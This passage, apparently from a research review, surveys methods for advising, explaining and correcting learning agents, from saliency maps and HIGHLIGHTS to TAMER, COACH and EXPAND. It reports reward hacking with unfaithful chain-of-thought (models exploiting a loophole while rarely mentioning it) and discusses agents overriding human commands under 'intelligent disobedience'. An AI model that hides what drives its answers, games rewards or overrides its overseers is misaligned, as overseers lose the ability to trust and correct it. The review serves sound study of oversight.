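People also can't predict how a robot will respond to instructions in free language. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) report in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* that similar instructions can produce very different behaviour, and that no wording will produce some behaviours. They use a second model to search for wordings that work, and it keeps the original instruction when it predicts no benefit. In familiar settings this improved performance by 24.7 per cent in simulation and 65.0 per cent on a real robot arm. The search helps the robot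 finish its task, but a supervisor who depends on it doesn't really share a vocabulary with the robot.

Large language models have therefore weakened the case for building a list of concepts by hand. They already have everyday vocabulary and make common objects much easier to ground. But words must still mean the same thing to the person and the agent, and language models may have made a missing concept harder to notice. A vehicle with a list of 30 concepts can report that "slippery" isn't on it, while a language model will accept the word even if nothing in the vehicle's behaviour depends on it.

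### Measuring whether the advice worked

Advice can also have too much effect. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, gave language models feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" and found that simply adding it to the prompt changed other writing as well. Their method trains the model on three sets of requests. For the feedback "answer Python coding questions with code only", a request for a Python program is in scope, a question about C++ libraries is near scope, and one about the Haitian revolution is out of scope. Training minimises

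L = L_change(in scope) + λ₁ L_keep(out of scope) + λ₂ L_keep(near scope)

where L_change rewards the revised answers, L_keep penalises departures from the original ones, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly to protect existing behaviour. The method followed feedback about as well as prompting did and reduced overgeneralisation by 30 per cent.

A test of the delivery vehicle can use the same division. In this invented example, the vehicle drove all 100 stretches of road at full speed before the advice. The table counts the stretches it handles correctly after the advice, by slowing on wet roads and keeping its speed on dry ones.

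| What the vehicle learned | Wet from rain (20) | Wet for other reasons (20) | Dry but looks wet (20) | Plainly dry (40) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60% |
| To slow down when it rains | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 80% |
| To slow down on dark, shiny surfaces | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 80% |
| Roughly what the supervisor meant | 18 | 17 | 17 | 40 | 92% |

Two vehicles average 80 per cent but have opposite faults. One drives through flooded streets at full speed, and the other drives too slowly on fresh tarmac. The average also depends on the mix of roads. If only 10 of the 100 stretches were wet, the vehicle that learned nothing would score 90 per cent.

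A better report gives the effect of the advice in each group g separately:

Δ_g = P(slows | g, after advice) − P(slows | g, before advice)

Ideally, Δ is 1 for both kinds of wet road and 0 for both kinds of dry road. Subtracting the earlier rate avoids attributing to the advice any slowing that the vehicle already did in the rain.

Repeating the test later shows whether the advice lasts. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026) describes persistent advising, in which the agent stores each piece of advice with the state in which it arrived and reuses it when that state recurs, so the person doesn't have to repeat it. Because no two camera images of a road are identical, the agent must judge which states are similar enough to count as the same. If it matches too strictly, a vehicle advised to slow down during rain would slow only in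 rain. If it matches too loosely, the vehicle would avoid fresh tarmac because it looks like something it was told to avoid.

### Taking advice and obeying

An advisable agent uses advice to change how it acts in the future. If a supervisor says "brake now" as a vehicle approaches a puddle, an advisable vehicle will also slow down for the next puddle, while a merely obedient one will brake only when told. An advisable vehicle may also question the advice, because the supervisor wants it to achieve its purpose and may have worded it badly.

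Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, uses the guide dog as a model because it is trained to refuse when its handler orders it into traffic. A machine that did the same would need to keep a standing goal such as the handler's safety, interpret the immediate goal of a command, infer the plan behind it, check that plan against both goals, and resolve any conflict. It could do so by asking the handler, proposing an alternative or, if necessary, overriding the command. For example, if a handler asks a guide robot for a turn that is safe in itself but leads towards a crossing the handler can't manage, the robot can immediately suggest another route to the destination.

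An agent can refuse advice in this way only if it understands the advice. A vehicle that keeps its speed because it can't recognise a wet road has failed to follow the advice, though a bystander may think it refused. This is one reason for an agent to show how it has interpreted advice before acting on it. If the vehicle asked whether wet leaves count, for example, the supervisor could see how it defines a wet road and change the definition.

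People also give bad advice. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) notes that experts may have to advise on subjects close to but outside their own field, and lets them say that a choice is "likely" bad instead of ruling it out. To detect errors, an agent needs some standard independent of the advice. Najar and Chetouani point out that while a system is only learning what a signal means, advice can't count as wrong, because it is the system's reference. Once the system also uses the advice to learn a task, the advice may be wrong for that task, and the system can check it against its rewards. But if the reward leaves out what the person wants, as with the tomato soup, the system will mistake good advice for bad.

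Conflicting advice can cancel out without anyone noticing. Suppose one supervisor wants the value of driving slowly in the wet to exceed that of driving fast by a margin β, and another wants the reverse. Under soft constraints like those of Torrey's team, let d be the value of slow minus the value of fast. The two shortfalls are β − d and β + d, which add up to 2β for any d between −β and β. Within that range the advice has no influence, and d depends only on the agent's own experience. Both supervisors would assume that the vehicle had followed their advice. It would be better for the vehicle to report the conflict and ask which instruction takes priority, or whether they apply to different roads.

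However, Mirsky warns that frequent questions can be intrusive. A simple rule is to ask when p × L > c, where p is the chance that the agent has misread the advice, L is the loss if it has, and c is the loss from interrupting. If a question takes one minute of the supervisor's time and a misreading would waste 30, the vehicle should ask whenever the chance of a misreading exceeds one in 30, and at a much lower chance if a mistake could injure someone.

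Mirsky would allow very autonomous agents to go further, such as a warehouse robot breaking through its fence to remove explosives from a fire. This freedom is much harder to defend for an agent whose faults people are still correcting, because the faulty policy would determine whether the agent accepts the correction. Such an agent can question any advice and decline an action that would cause immediate harm, but it should always accept an instruction to stop.

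## How a learned policy is explained to a human partner

To correct an agent rather than just stop it, a person usually needs some explanation of its policy. When the policy is a neural network, someone has to construct that explanation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain the whole policy, one sequence of events or one action. The methods also differ in what advice they help a person give, and each can mislead in a different way.

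### Maps of what the agent responds to

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most affect an agent's decision. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps for agents that play old Atari video games from the screen image. Their method blurs one small patch of the screen at a time and measures how much the agent's output changes. The blurred image is

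Φ(I_t, i, j) = I_t ⊙ (1 − M(i, j)) + A(I_t) ⊙ M(i, j)

Here I_t is the screen at time t, A(I_t) is a blurred copy of it, and M(i, j) is a mask that is strongest at the point (i, j) and fades out around it. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel, so the formula puts a soft-edged smudge at (i, j) and leaves the rest of the screen sharp. The saliency of that point is

S(t, i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I_1:t) − π_u(I′_1:t)‖²

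where π_u is the list of raw scores that the network gives to the possible actions, I_1:t is the sequence of screens so far, and I′_1:t is the same sequence with the smudge in the latest one. Suppose an agent scores "left" at 2, "stay" at 1 and "right" at 0. If blurring the ball changes all three scores to 1, the ball's saliency is ½ × (1² + 0² + 1²) = 1. If blurring a patch of background only lowers the score for "left" to 1.9, the saliency there is 0.005.

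The viewer sees the game overlaid with coloured highlights. Blue marks places where blurring the image changes the agent's choice of action, and red marks places where it changes the agent's estimate of future reward.

Such a map can expose a fault that isn't visible in the agent's behaviour. Greydanus's team trained agents to copy an expert player. Some agents saw extra pixels at the top of the screen that revealed the expert's most likely move, while control agents saw random pixels there. Both kinds played at human level or better, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching. The maps showed the difference clearly, because the agents with real hints focused on the hint pixels. When 31 students watched one agent of each kind play without maps, 48.4 per cent thought the agent with real hints had the more robust strategy. After they saw the maps, 25.8 per cent did, and the share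 choosing the control agent rose from 35.5 to 58.1 per cent. The students always saw the plain videos first, so some of the change may be due to seeing the agents a second time.

After seeing a map, a person can advise the agent to attend to something or ignore it. In a version of *Pac-Man*, the maps showed that several half-trained agents weren't tracking the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the reward, and they found that the agent wasn't penalized for being caught by a ghost. The map directed attention to the cause of a problem that was already obvious from watching the agent run into ghosts.

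### What a glowing region doesn't show

People tend to read a saliency map as showing what the agent has understood. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that drew on saliency maps, only three of which came with more direct experimental evidence. They then tested three claims of this type by changing the state of the game, such as the position of an object, and checking whether the map changed as the claim implied.

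In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall, and the map highlights the tunnel, which suggests that the agents aim for it. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the whole wall moves sideways. Instead, it weakened when the researchers moved the wall left and strengthened when they moved it right. Whether or not the agent had learned about tunnels, its response depended on the tunnel's location.

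In *Amidar*, a maze game, the saliency maps highlighted the displayed score throughout. Atrey's team altered the score on the screen in four ways, for example by resetting it to zero every few steps. The agents' reward varied with the change, typically because they died early, but the highlighting hardly varied. The third claim was that the maps highlight enemies more brightly when they are close, as they would if the agent had learned to watch for nearby danger. People watching the maps had thought this was true, but measurements showed no consistent relationship between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies closer or further away made almost no difference.

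Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent but can't explain it by themselves. The hint-pixel test could still succeed because the hints occupied a fixed patch of the screen with no other role, so knowing where the agent was sensitive was enough to know what it was using. Most objects can matter to an agent for several reasons. If a cooking agent's map highlights the pot, the agent may be counting the onions, watching the timer or using the pot as a landmark, and each possibility calls for different advice. A person can use the map to decide what to investigate before giving advice.

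### Summaries of the moments that matter

A saliency map concerns one decision, and someone looking for faults needs to see the agent in many situations. Most of them will be uneventful. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, therefore select short clips automatically. Their program takes the agent's policy, its Q-values and a simulator, and scores each state by the difference between the best and worst available actions:

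I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

A large difference between the rewards an agent expects from its best and worst actions means that it expects its choice to matter. In experiments with a *Pac-Man* game, a program that summarizes the agent's behavior ran 50 simulations and kept the five moments with the largest differences, each in a 40-step clip. A variant compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary to avoid showing the same kind of situation repeatedly.

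Other researchers measure the spread differently. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, subtract the average Q-value from the highest. *I Don't Think So* (2021) describes a version that subtracts the second-highest value instead. The choice affects which moments a person sees, as these invented Q-values for a delivery vehicle show.

| Situation | Brake | Keep going | Steer left | Steer right | Best − worst | Best − average | Best − second |
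|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 9 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Pedestrian ahead | 10 | −30 | −10 | −10 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Canal on the right | 10 | 10 | 10 | −30 | 40 | 10 | 0 |

The first measure rates the canal as important as the pedestrian, although three of the four actions beside the canal are safe. The last measure gives the canal no importance. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure is sensitive to the number of possible actions. If the vehicle gained one more action that was disastrous everywhere, such as reversing at full speed, every state would look important.

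Huang's team describe how a person might use such a summary. Suppose a self-driving car treats three situations as critical and stops in all of them: a red light, a pedestrian on a crossing, and an empty crossing. A viewer can see that the third is a mistake and decline to ride. Another might notice that no clip shows a pedestrian away from a crossing, and prepare to take over if one appears. Either viewer could also turn the observation into a rule, such as "stop for people wherever they cross".

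People find it harder to notice what an explanation leaves out than to notice a mistake it shows. Huang and colleagues showed 72 people, in groups of about a dozen, different sets of critical states for an agent that plays *Pong*. People who saw the agent make a wrong move at a critical moment trusted it significantly less, but leaving out a critical state did not significantly lower trust ratings.

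Summaries that show the states where an agent's Q-values differ most between actions depend on what the agent has already learned. A vehicle that has never learned that wet roads are dangerous will value braking and keeping its speed about equally on them, so the summary won't include wet roads. Such summaries are good at revealing that an agent strongly prefers a wrong action, but they often miss ignorance, which is the more common reason for giving advice. Adding situations that a person has chosen is a sensible remedy. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also notes that states with a large spread in Q-values aren't necessarily the ones the agent is aiming for. In *Pac-Man*, they tend to be moments right beside food or close to a ghost, so the clips may show the agent's reactions but not its plan.

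A viewer still has to find the pattern in a handful of clips. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to find it instead. A rule-based program describes in words what the agent saw and did over 50 episodes, and the model condenses these descriptions into a paragraph. One summary described an agent that turns towards the nearest key or door once it has identified one. The researchers compared the model's summaries with summaries written by six experts and found substantial agreement and no significant fabrication.

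Even so, a language model can describe a plausible pattern that isn't there, and it can't report anything the first program left out of the log. If the log doesn't include the state of the floor, the model will describe a robot that slows on wet patches as slowing at random, or for whatever reason seems most likely.

### Answering "why this and not that?"

A person who is about to give advice often has an alternative in mind. A contrastive explanation compares what the agent did with that alternative, called the foil. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) developed a method for producing such explanations when the agent's model of the task is unreadable, for example because it is a neural network or a simulator. The method needs the agent's plan, the foil, a way to try out actions, and a list of user-supplied concepts, each with a classifier that detects it.

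If the foil fails, the program looks for the condition that was missing:

1. It runs the foil until an action fails.
2. It lists every concept that was absent at that moment. Each is a candidate for the missing condition.
3. It samples other states near the plan and the foil, and keeps those in which the same action works.
4. Whenever the action works without one of the candidates, it strikes that candidate off.
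5. It reports a candidate that survives. If none survives, the list of concepts is incomplete.

Suppose a supervisor asks why a warehouse robot didn't go straight through to the loading bay. In the simulator, the robot gets stuck at the door when the door is shut, the lights are off and its arm is untucked. In other samples, it gets through with the lights off and with its arm untucked, but never with the door shut, so the explanation is that the door has to be open. The supervisor can now give advice they would not have thought of before, such as "ask someone to open the door".

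The foil may also work but cost more than the agent's plan. In a modified version of the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent jumps over a skull on its way to a key, and a user might ask why it didn't attack the skull. The program finds the lowest cost it has observed for attacking when there is a skull to the left, and reports that the attack costs at least 500, whereas the agent's whole plan costs 20.

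Because the classifiers make mistakes, the full version of the method keeps a probability for each candidate and drops those that fall below 1 per cent, rather than eliminating a candidate after one contrary sample. Confidence in a condition grows more slowly when the concept is common. Finding a concept in a state where the action works multiplies the odds that it is a real condition by ten if the concept holds in 10 per cent of all states, but by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1, if it holds in 90 per cent. In one test the true condition was so common that the program ended with a confidence of just 0.51, although it had eliminated every other candidate.

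Sreedharan's team compared these explanations with saliency maps in a box-pushing puzzle whose players weren't told they had to turn on a switch before pushing. Each time players broke this rule, they saw an explanation. The 23 who read the missing condition finished in 44 seconds on average, and the 25 who saw a map finished in 134 seconds, even though every map highlighted the switch. The stated condition was clearly more useful, but the players were learning the rules of a puzzle rather than the faults of a policy.

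The difference matters because the method explains what would go wrong with the foil according to the agent's model of the task. That is the reason for the agent's choice only if the agent chooses well by that model. Sreedharan and colleagues assume it does, but a learned policy may avoid the closed door for some other reason, or for none that a person would recognise.

The method could still help with a faulty policy, because a person could correct the agent by asking a question. Suppose someone asked the frozen cook in Coordination Ring why it didn't take the onion from the counter. Simulating that action would show no missing condition and a better result. Sreedharan's team point out that when the foil is at least as good as the plan, the system could switch to it.

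Contrastive answers are also possible when several agents act at once. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, record which robots finish which tasks, and in what order, over many simulated runs. To answer "why don't robots 2 and 4 do task C when only task A is done?", their program searches for the shortest logical formula that separates this situation from the runs in which the two robots did C. If B always comes before C, the answer is that B must be finished first. If the robots acted independently and the record doesn't establish the order of B and C, the answer is that B *may* need to be finished, so that a supervisor doesn't treat a guess as a rule. The search becomes very slow as the number of relevant features grows, so someone has to choose in advance which ones could matter.

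### Live status messages

Someone working alongside an agent has little time for maps, clips or questions. They can take in a short message about what the agent is doing. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, built a message system for Overcooked-AI around an agent with two levels of policy. A *manager* looks at the kitchen and picks one of twelve subtasks, such as "pick up onion from dispenser", "place onion in pot", "serve soup" or "waiting". A *worker* then picks the movements that carry out the subtask:

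z_t ~ π_H(z | o_t)  a_t ~ π_W(a | o_t, z_t)

Here o_t is what the agent observes at step t, z_t is the subtask and a_t is the movement. The subtask controls what the worker does and has a name that a player understands, so the system can turn it directly into a message without a second model to infer what the network is doing.

Fernandes and Sardinha first tried showing every choice the manager made. In a pilot with eight students, the messages changed too often to follow, and many were irrelevant to what the player should do. They replaced this approach with four triggers, ranked by priority.

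| Trigger | When it applies | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | The player is on the agent's target square or within a square of its path | "Excuse me, I want to [subtask]" |
| Critical path | The subtask is essential to progress, such as adding the last onion | "I'll [subtask]" |
| Distance | The agent has walked a set number of squares since the last message | "I'm going to [subtask]" |
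| Subtask change | The manager has switched to a new subtask | "Now I'll [subtask]" |

After each message, the system sends nothing for six seconds, whatever happens, so an 80-second game can have at most 14 messages. The manager makes about 60 choices during each six-second gap, because the game runs at ten steps a second. Some players read the messages in a bar at the bottom of the screen, where each stayed for four seconds, and others heard the same words through a speech synthesiser.

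The manager's choices of subtask are the system's main weakness. It chooses again at every step, using only the current observation, and nothing in the policy makes it keep the previous subtask. Suppose that, at each step of a walk to the onion dispenser, it has a 98 per cent chance of picking "get an onion" again. Over a three-second walk of 30 steps, the chance that it picks this subtask every time is 0.98³⁰, or about 55 per cent. The message "I'm going to get an onion" would therefore be accurate when it appears but have about a 45 per cent chance of being out of date before the agent arrives.

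When a person says the same words, their partner can normally rely on them to finish the job unless there is a reason not to, and to mention it if they change their mind. The agent has no such disposition, and its message can even cause it to switch tasks. If the agent says it wants to get past and the player steps aside, the state of the kitchen changes, and the manager may then select another subtask. The six-second silence makes this worse, because the correction may come too late. One participant complained that the agent repeatedly announced one task and then did another. The messages did not significantly improve scores, and players who heard them aloud felt less of a bond with the agent.

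Fernandes and Sardinha propose a manager that commits to a subtask for longer than one step. This seems the right fix, since rewording the current messages would not make them reliable. However, an agent that must finish its subtask reacts more slowly when the player does something unexpected. A reasonable compromise would be for the agent to keep its subtask until it is finished or a listed event occurs, and to announce that event.

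A status message makes it easy for a player to tell the agent to switch to a different subtask, for example by saying "no, get a dish". The experiment gave players no way to say this, and one of them remarked on it. General rules are harder to derive from the message, because it gives the subtask but not the reason for it. A player who reads "I'm going to get an onion from the dispenser" doesn't learn whether the agent has rejected the onion on the counter or doesn't respond to it.

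### The written reasoning of language-model agents

Agents that run on large language models often write out their reasoning before they act. A household robot's controller might write that a plate is dirty and that dirty plates go in the sink, and then issue a command. Producing this explanation requires no separate method, and it is in the same everyday language people use to give advice. A person who disagrees can dispute the stated reason, for example by saying, "That plate isn't dirty, it has a pattern on it."

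The model writes its reasoning one word at a time, and each word becomes part of the input for what follows, so the reasoning can shape the action. However, the text is not a record of the network's computation, and other influences can affect the action without appearing in the text.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic measured how often models' written reasoning leaves out what changed their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently caused the switch, so a faithful explanation would mention it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a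 loophole that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to use the loophole on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

Another test from the same year gave far lower figures. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) asked models in separate questions whether X was greater than Y and whether Y was greater than X, then looked for cases where a model argued for the same answer to both. OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini did so on 13 per cent of the pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed to reason at length, on 0.04 per cent. The two results for Claude are compatible because the first study counted only cases in which a hidden influence had already changed the answer, while the second counted all pairs, including the great majority in which nothing was biasing the model's answer.

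The first figure is more relevant to someone overseeing an agent, because they read the reasoning most closely when they suspect something has gone wrong. Both studies used questions rather than long tasks with a human partner, and newer models may behave differently. But in general, a reason's absence from the text is weak evidence that it played no part. A person who talks the robot out of a stated reason should still check that it handles the next plate differently.

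### Readable policies and readable copies

The surest way to get a faithful explanation is to train a policy that people can read. Saulières separates such policies from *surrogates*, which are simpler models that imitate an opaque policy. A small decision tree can serve as either. If the tree itself chooses the actions, a person who reads it correctly knows what determines them. If the tree is a surrogate, the opaque policy still chooses the actions, and the tree explains them only as accurately as it imitates that policy. A person can also correct the agent by changing a branch of the tree, but only if the tree is the policy itself.

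Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, show how to make a surrogate. Their program runs a trained agent for 1,000 episodes and records each state with the action that the agent took. It then fits a simple model, such as a decision tree, to predict the action from the state. Researchers judge the result by its *fidelity*, or how often it agrees with the original:

Fidelity = P(π̂(s) = π(s)), for states s that the agent visits

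where π is the agent's policy and π̂ is the surrogate. Decision trees generally did better than the alternatives in Qian's experiments. But high fidelity can be easy to obtain. In one of the games, an agent took the same action throughout, and a surrogate consisting of that single action would have agreed with it every time without explaining anything.

High fidelity can also go with a completely wrong account of the cause. Imagine a warehouse robot that stops when its camera picks up glare from the floor and takes no notice of people. Glare is common near the packing tables, where most of the people are. An invented log of 1,000 decisions might look like this:

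| | Person nearby | Nobody nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Glare: the robot stops | 45 | 5 |
| No glare: the robot drives on | 5 | 945 |

A surrogate with the rule "stop if a person is nearby" agrees with the robot in 45 + 945 = 990 of 1,000 cases, so its fidelity is 99 per cent. That may be good enough for a worker who only wants to know when the robot will stop, but the rule would do more harm than good for a supervisor who wants to change the robot's behaviour.

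Suppose the supervisor thinks the robot stops too often. Having read the rule, they advise it to keep going unless a person is within two metres. The robot still stops for glare, because people never made it stop. The supervisor may conclude that the robot doesn't take advice and reword the instruction, though no wording would work. If the robot does learn to follow the advice, it learns to keep driving near people when it should have learned to stop for them. Meanwhile, the supervisor believes the robot already stops for people, so they have no reason to look at the five cases in which it didn't.

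If the policy had been readable, the supervisor would have seen both faults, a branch for glare and no branch for people. But a tree with thousands of branches is too large to read in practice, and a branch labelled "person nearby" misleads if the detector behind it responds to something else. Qian's trees are also hard to interpret because they branch on 16 unnamed features that a network extracts from the screen. The researchers use a language model to put the trees into words, which adds another step where the explanation can differ from the policy.

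An explanation can also be faithful but cover only part of an agent's decision. Fernandes and Sardinha's messages give the subtask that actually directs the worker, but not the reason the manager picked it, because the manager is a neural network whose choices people can't interpret.

Before acting on a post hoc explanation, a person should test it as Atrey's team tested saliency maps, by changing the supposed cause and watching what the agent does. The supervisor could shine a lamp on the floor of an empty aisle, and put a dummy in the robot's path where the floor is dull. The robot would stop for the lamp and drive on towards the dummy. These two trials would show that it reacts to light on the floor and not to a person in its path, which 1,000 logged decisions had obscured.

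## How people's feedback and reasons change a policy during training

The lamp and the dummy would show a supervisor what the warehouse robot reacts to, but they wouldn't change how it behaves. The easiest way to retrain it is to watch it work and press a button for "good" or "bad". Each press carries very little information. If the supervisor presses "bad" as the robot drives towards the dummy, the robot doesn't learn which action would have been better. If only one of five possible actions is right, even a robot that never repeats a mistake needs three tries on average to get a "good", and it has then learned what to do in only one situation.

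Approval can also do harm. Suppose glare on the floor makes the robot stop in an aisle, and a worker happens to be in front of it. The supervisor approves because of the worker, but the approval reinforces stopping for glare.

### Three interpretations of the same button

The simplest way to use the button is to add each press to the agent's reward. An agent that maximises its total reward may then find ways to collect praise. For example, a robot praised for backing away from people could learn to approach them so that it can back away again. Three well-known methods avoid this by treating each press as a comment on what the agent just did, but they differ in how they interpret it.

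| Method | What "good" means | What one press changes |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | The trainer gives this action a score of about +1 | The agent's prediction of the trainer's score |
| COACH | This action is better than what the agent usually does here | The probability that the agent takes the action |
| Policy shaping | This is the right action here | The balance of evidence for and against the action |

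*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, in which an agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the signal a trainer would give for action a in state s. After each signal h, the agent moves its prediction a little towards h, and it always takes the action with the highest predicted signal. It doesn't add up future signals, because the trainer has presumably considered the consequences before giving a signal. It also learns nothing from silence, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

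People react late, so the agent has to work out which action a button press refers to. TAMER divides the credit according to the probability that the trainer meant each recent action. In one experiment, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that reaction times were spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. The most recent action then gets no credit, the one before it gets 25 per cent, and the two before that get 37.5 per cent each.

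Nine people trained TAMER agents to play *Tetris* by giving them feedback. By the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines a game, while the strongest methods without a trainer had learned nothing after 100 games. Those methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, so the agents trained by people learned faster at first but did not reach the best final performance. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

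Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this by asking people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the participant's group. In the third round, the dog took the same passable route for every group, and participants rated its first step from −50 to 50. The average rating was 9.8 if the dog had previously been bad, −18.3 if passable and −10.8 if good.

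The same action therefore earned praise or blame depending on what had come before. MacGlashan's team model such feedback as the *advantage* of an action:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

where V^π(s) is the return the agent can expect if it carries on with its current policy. Suppose a worker is in the robot's path, and driving on is worth 2, slowing down 6 and stopping 10. If the robot nearly always drives on, V is about 2 and slowing down has an advantage of +4. Once it has learned to stop, V is about 10 and slowing down has an advantage of −4. The advantage of stopping shrinks towards zero as the robot adopts it, so the trainer can gradually fall silent.

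COACH, the team's algorithm, puts the trainer's feedback f where a standard learning rule would have the advantage:

θ ← θ + α f ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s)

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy, α is the learning rate, and the last term is the direction of change that makes the action more probable. Praise moves the policy in that direction and blame moves it the other way. If the feedback equals the advantage, this rule leads to a policy that no small change would improve. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence under the same assumption for a variant that spreads each signal over earlier actions. A neural-network version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) allows only feedback values of −1, 0 or 1, so the signal gives the direction of the change but not its size.

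The dog study only partly supports the assumption. A dog that repeated its passable route did what its policy led people to expect, so its advantage was zero, yet people rated it negatively. They seem to have compared the dog with the ideal route as well as with its own past behavior. Trainers also have to infer the agent's current policy by watching it. An explanation from the agent might make their feedback more accurate, though MacGlashan and colleagues leave open how much people's understanding of a policy differs from the actual policy.

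The team used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. One of the researchers was the trainer, so this shows what a skilled person can do with the method. TAMER learned only the three simpler behaviours, and the team constructed a case in which praise made the TAMER-trained robot behave worse. They rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still, but a single reward for this made it drive forward, because that reward was far below the high score TAMER had learned to predict for staying still. Under COACH, by contrast, any praise makes an action more likely.

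In policy shaping, the agent treats each press as a possibly mistaken label. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, assume that a label is correct with probability C. If an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is a right action is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C at 0.8, one "right" label gives an action a probability of 0.80, two give it 0.94 and three give it 0.98. The agent multiplies the policy it derives from the labels by the policy it has learned from its rewards. If its only actions are driving on and stopping, and experience gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, one "right" for stopping gives them label probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The products are 0.12 for driving on and 0.32 for stopping, so the agent now stops with a probability of 0.32/0.44, or about 73 per cent.

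Griffith and colleagues tested this with a simulated teacher in two small games, *Pac-Man* and *Frogger*. They scored each method on a scale where 0 means no better than learning without a teacher. When the teacher judged every action correctly, policy shaping scored 0.77 in *Pac-Man*, compared with 0.54 for the simpler method of adding the feedback to the reward. When the teacher judged half the actions and was right 80 per cent of the time, policy shaping scored 0.13 in *Pac-Man* and the simpler method 0.17, but policy shaping still scored higher in *Frogger*.

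Real trainers may be harder to learn from than this teacher, whose errors were random. If people praise a mediocre action because it improves on a bad one, their errors will consistently favor the mediocre action. A robot that received five "rights" for slowing down would need five "wrongs" to return to even odds.

### EXPAND: a judgement with its reason

None of these three methods would help with the worker and the glare, because the supervisor's "good" counts in favour of stopping in that state without identifying which part of the state mattered. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2021) presents EXPAND, a method that lets the trainer add that information by marking objects in the image. The trainer explains their feedback to the agent this way, but sees only the agent's behaviour and current action, not its reasons.

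Every few games, the program replays a recent one as a video. The trainer presses a key for "good" or "bad" and draws boxes around whatever mattered for the decision. An object tracker can suggest the boxes to save work. In the driving game *Enduro*, it outlines all the lanes and cars, and the trainer removes the irrelevant ones. The program applies each judgement to the images shown between 2 and 0.2 seconds earlier, on the assumption that the same objects mattered throughout.

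The agent is a Q-learner with a neural network. At each training step it learns once from the game's rewards and once from the stored judgements. EXPAND defines the advantage of an action relative to the best one available, rather than to the agent's usual behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − max_a′ Q(s, a′)

This is zero for the action the agent currently prefers and negative for all others. "Good" means that the advantage should be zero, and "bad" means that it should be negative, whatever the agent's current policy. The *advantage loss* measures how far the Q-values are from agreeing with the trainer:

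"Good": L_A = max_a′ Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)

"Bad": L_A = Q(s, a) − [max_a′≠a Q(s, a′) − m] if a is the preferred action, and 0 otherwise

The margin m, which was 0.05 in the experiments, keeps the loss above zero when two actions are tied.

Suppose the robot faces the dummy on a dull floor, and its Q-values are 0.80 for driving on, 0.70 for turning round and 0.50 for stopping. If the robot stops and the supervisor presses "good", the loss is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. Training reduces it by raising the value of stopping and lowering that of driving on, until stopping is the best action. If the robot drives on and the supervisor presses "bad", the loss is 0.80 − (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.15. Training lowers the value of driving on until another action overtakes it. This is likely to be turning round, even if the supervisor wanted the robot to stop.

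The boxes come in at the next step. EXPAND makes five copies of each judged image in which everything outside the boxes is blurred to a different degree:

x′ = M ⊙ x + (1 − M) ⊙ G(x)

Here x is the image, G(x) is a blurred version of it, and M is 1 inside the boxes and 0 elsewhere. The paper's printed equation swaps M and 1 − M, which would blur the marked objects and leave the rest sharp. The formula above instead follows the paper's text and the team's slides, which both describe blurring the irrelevant regions.

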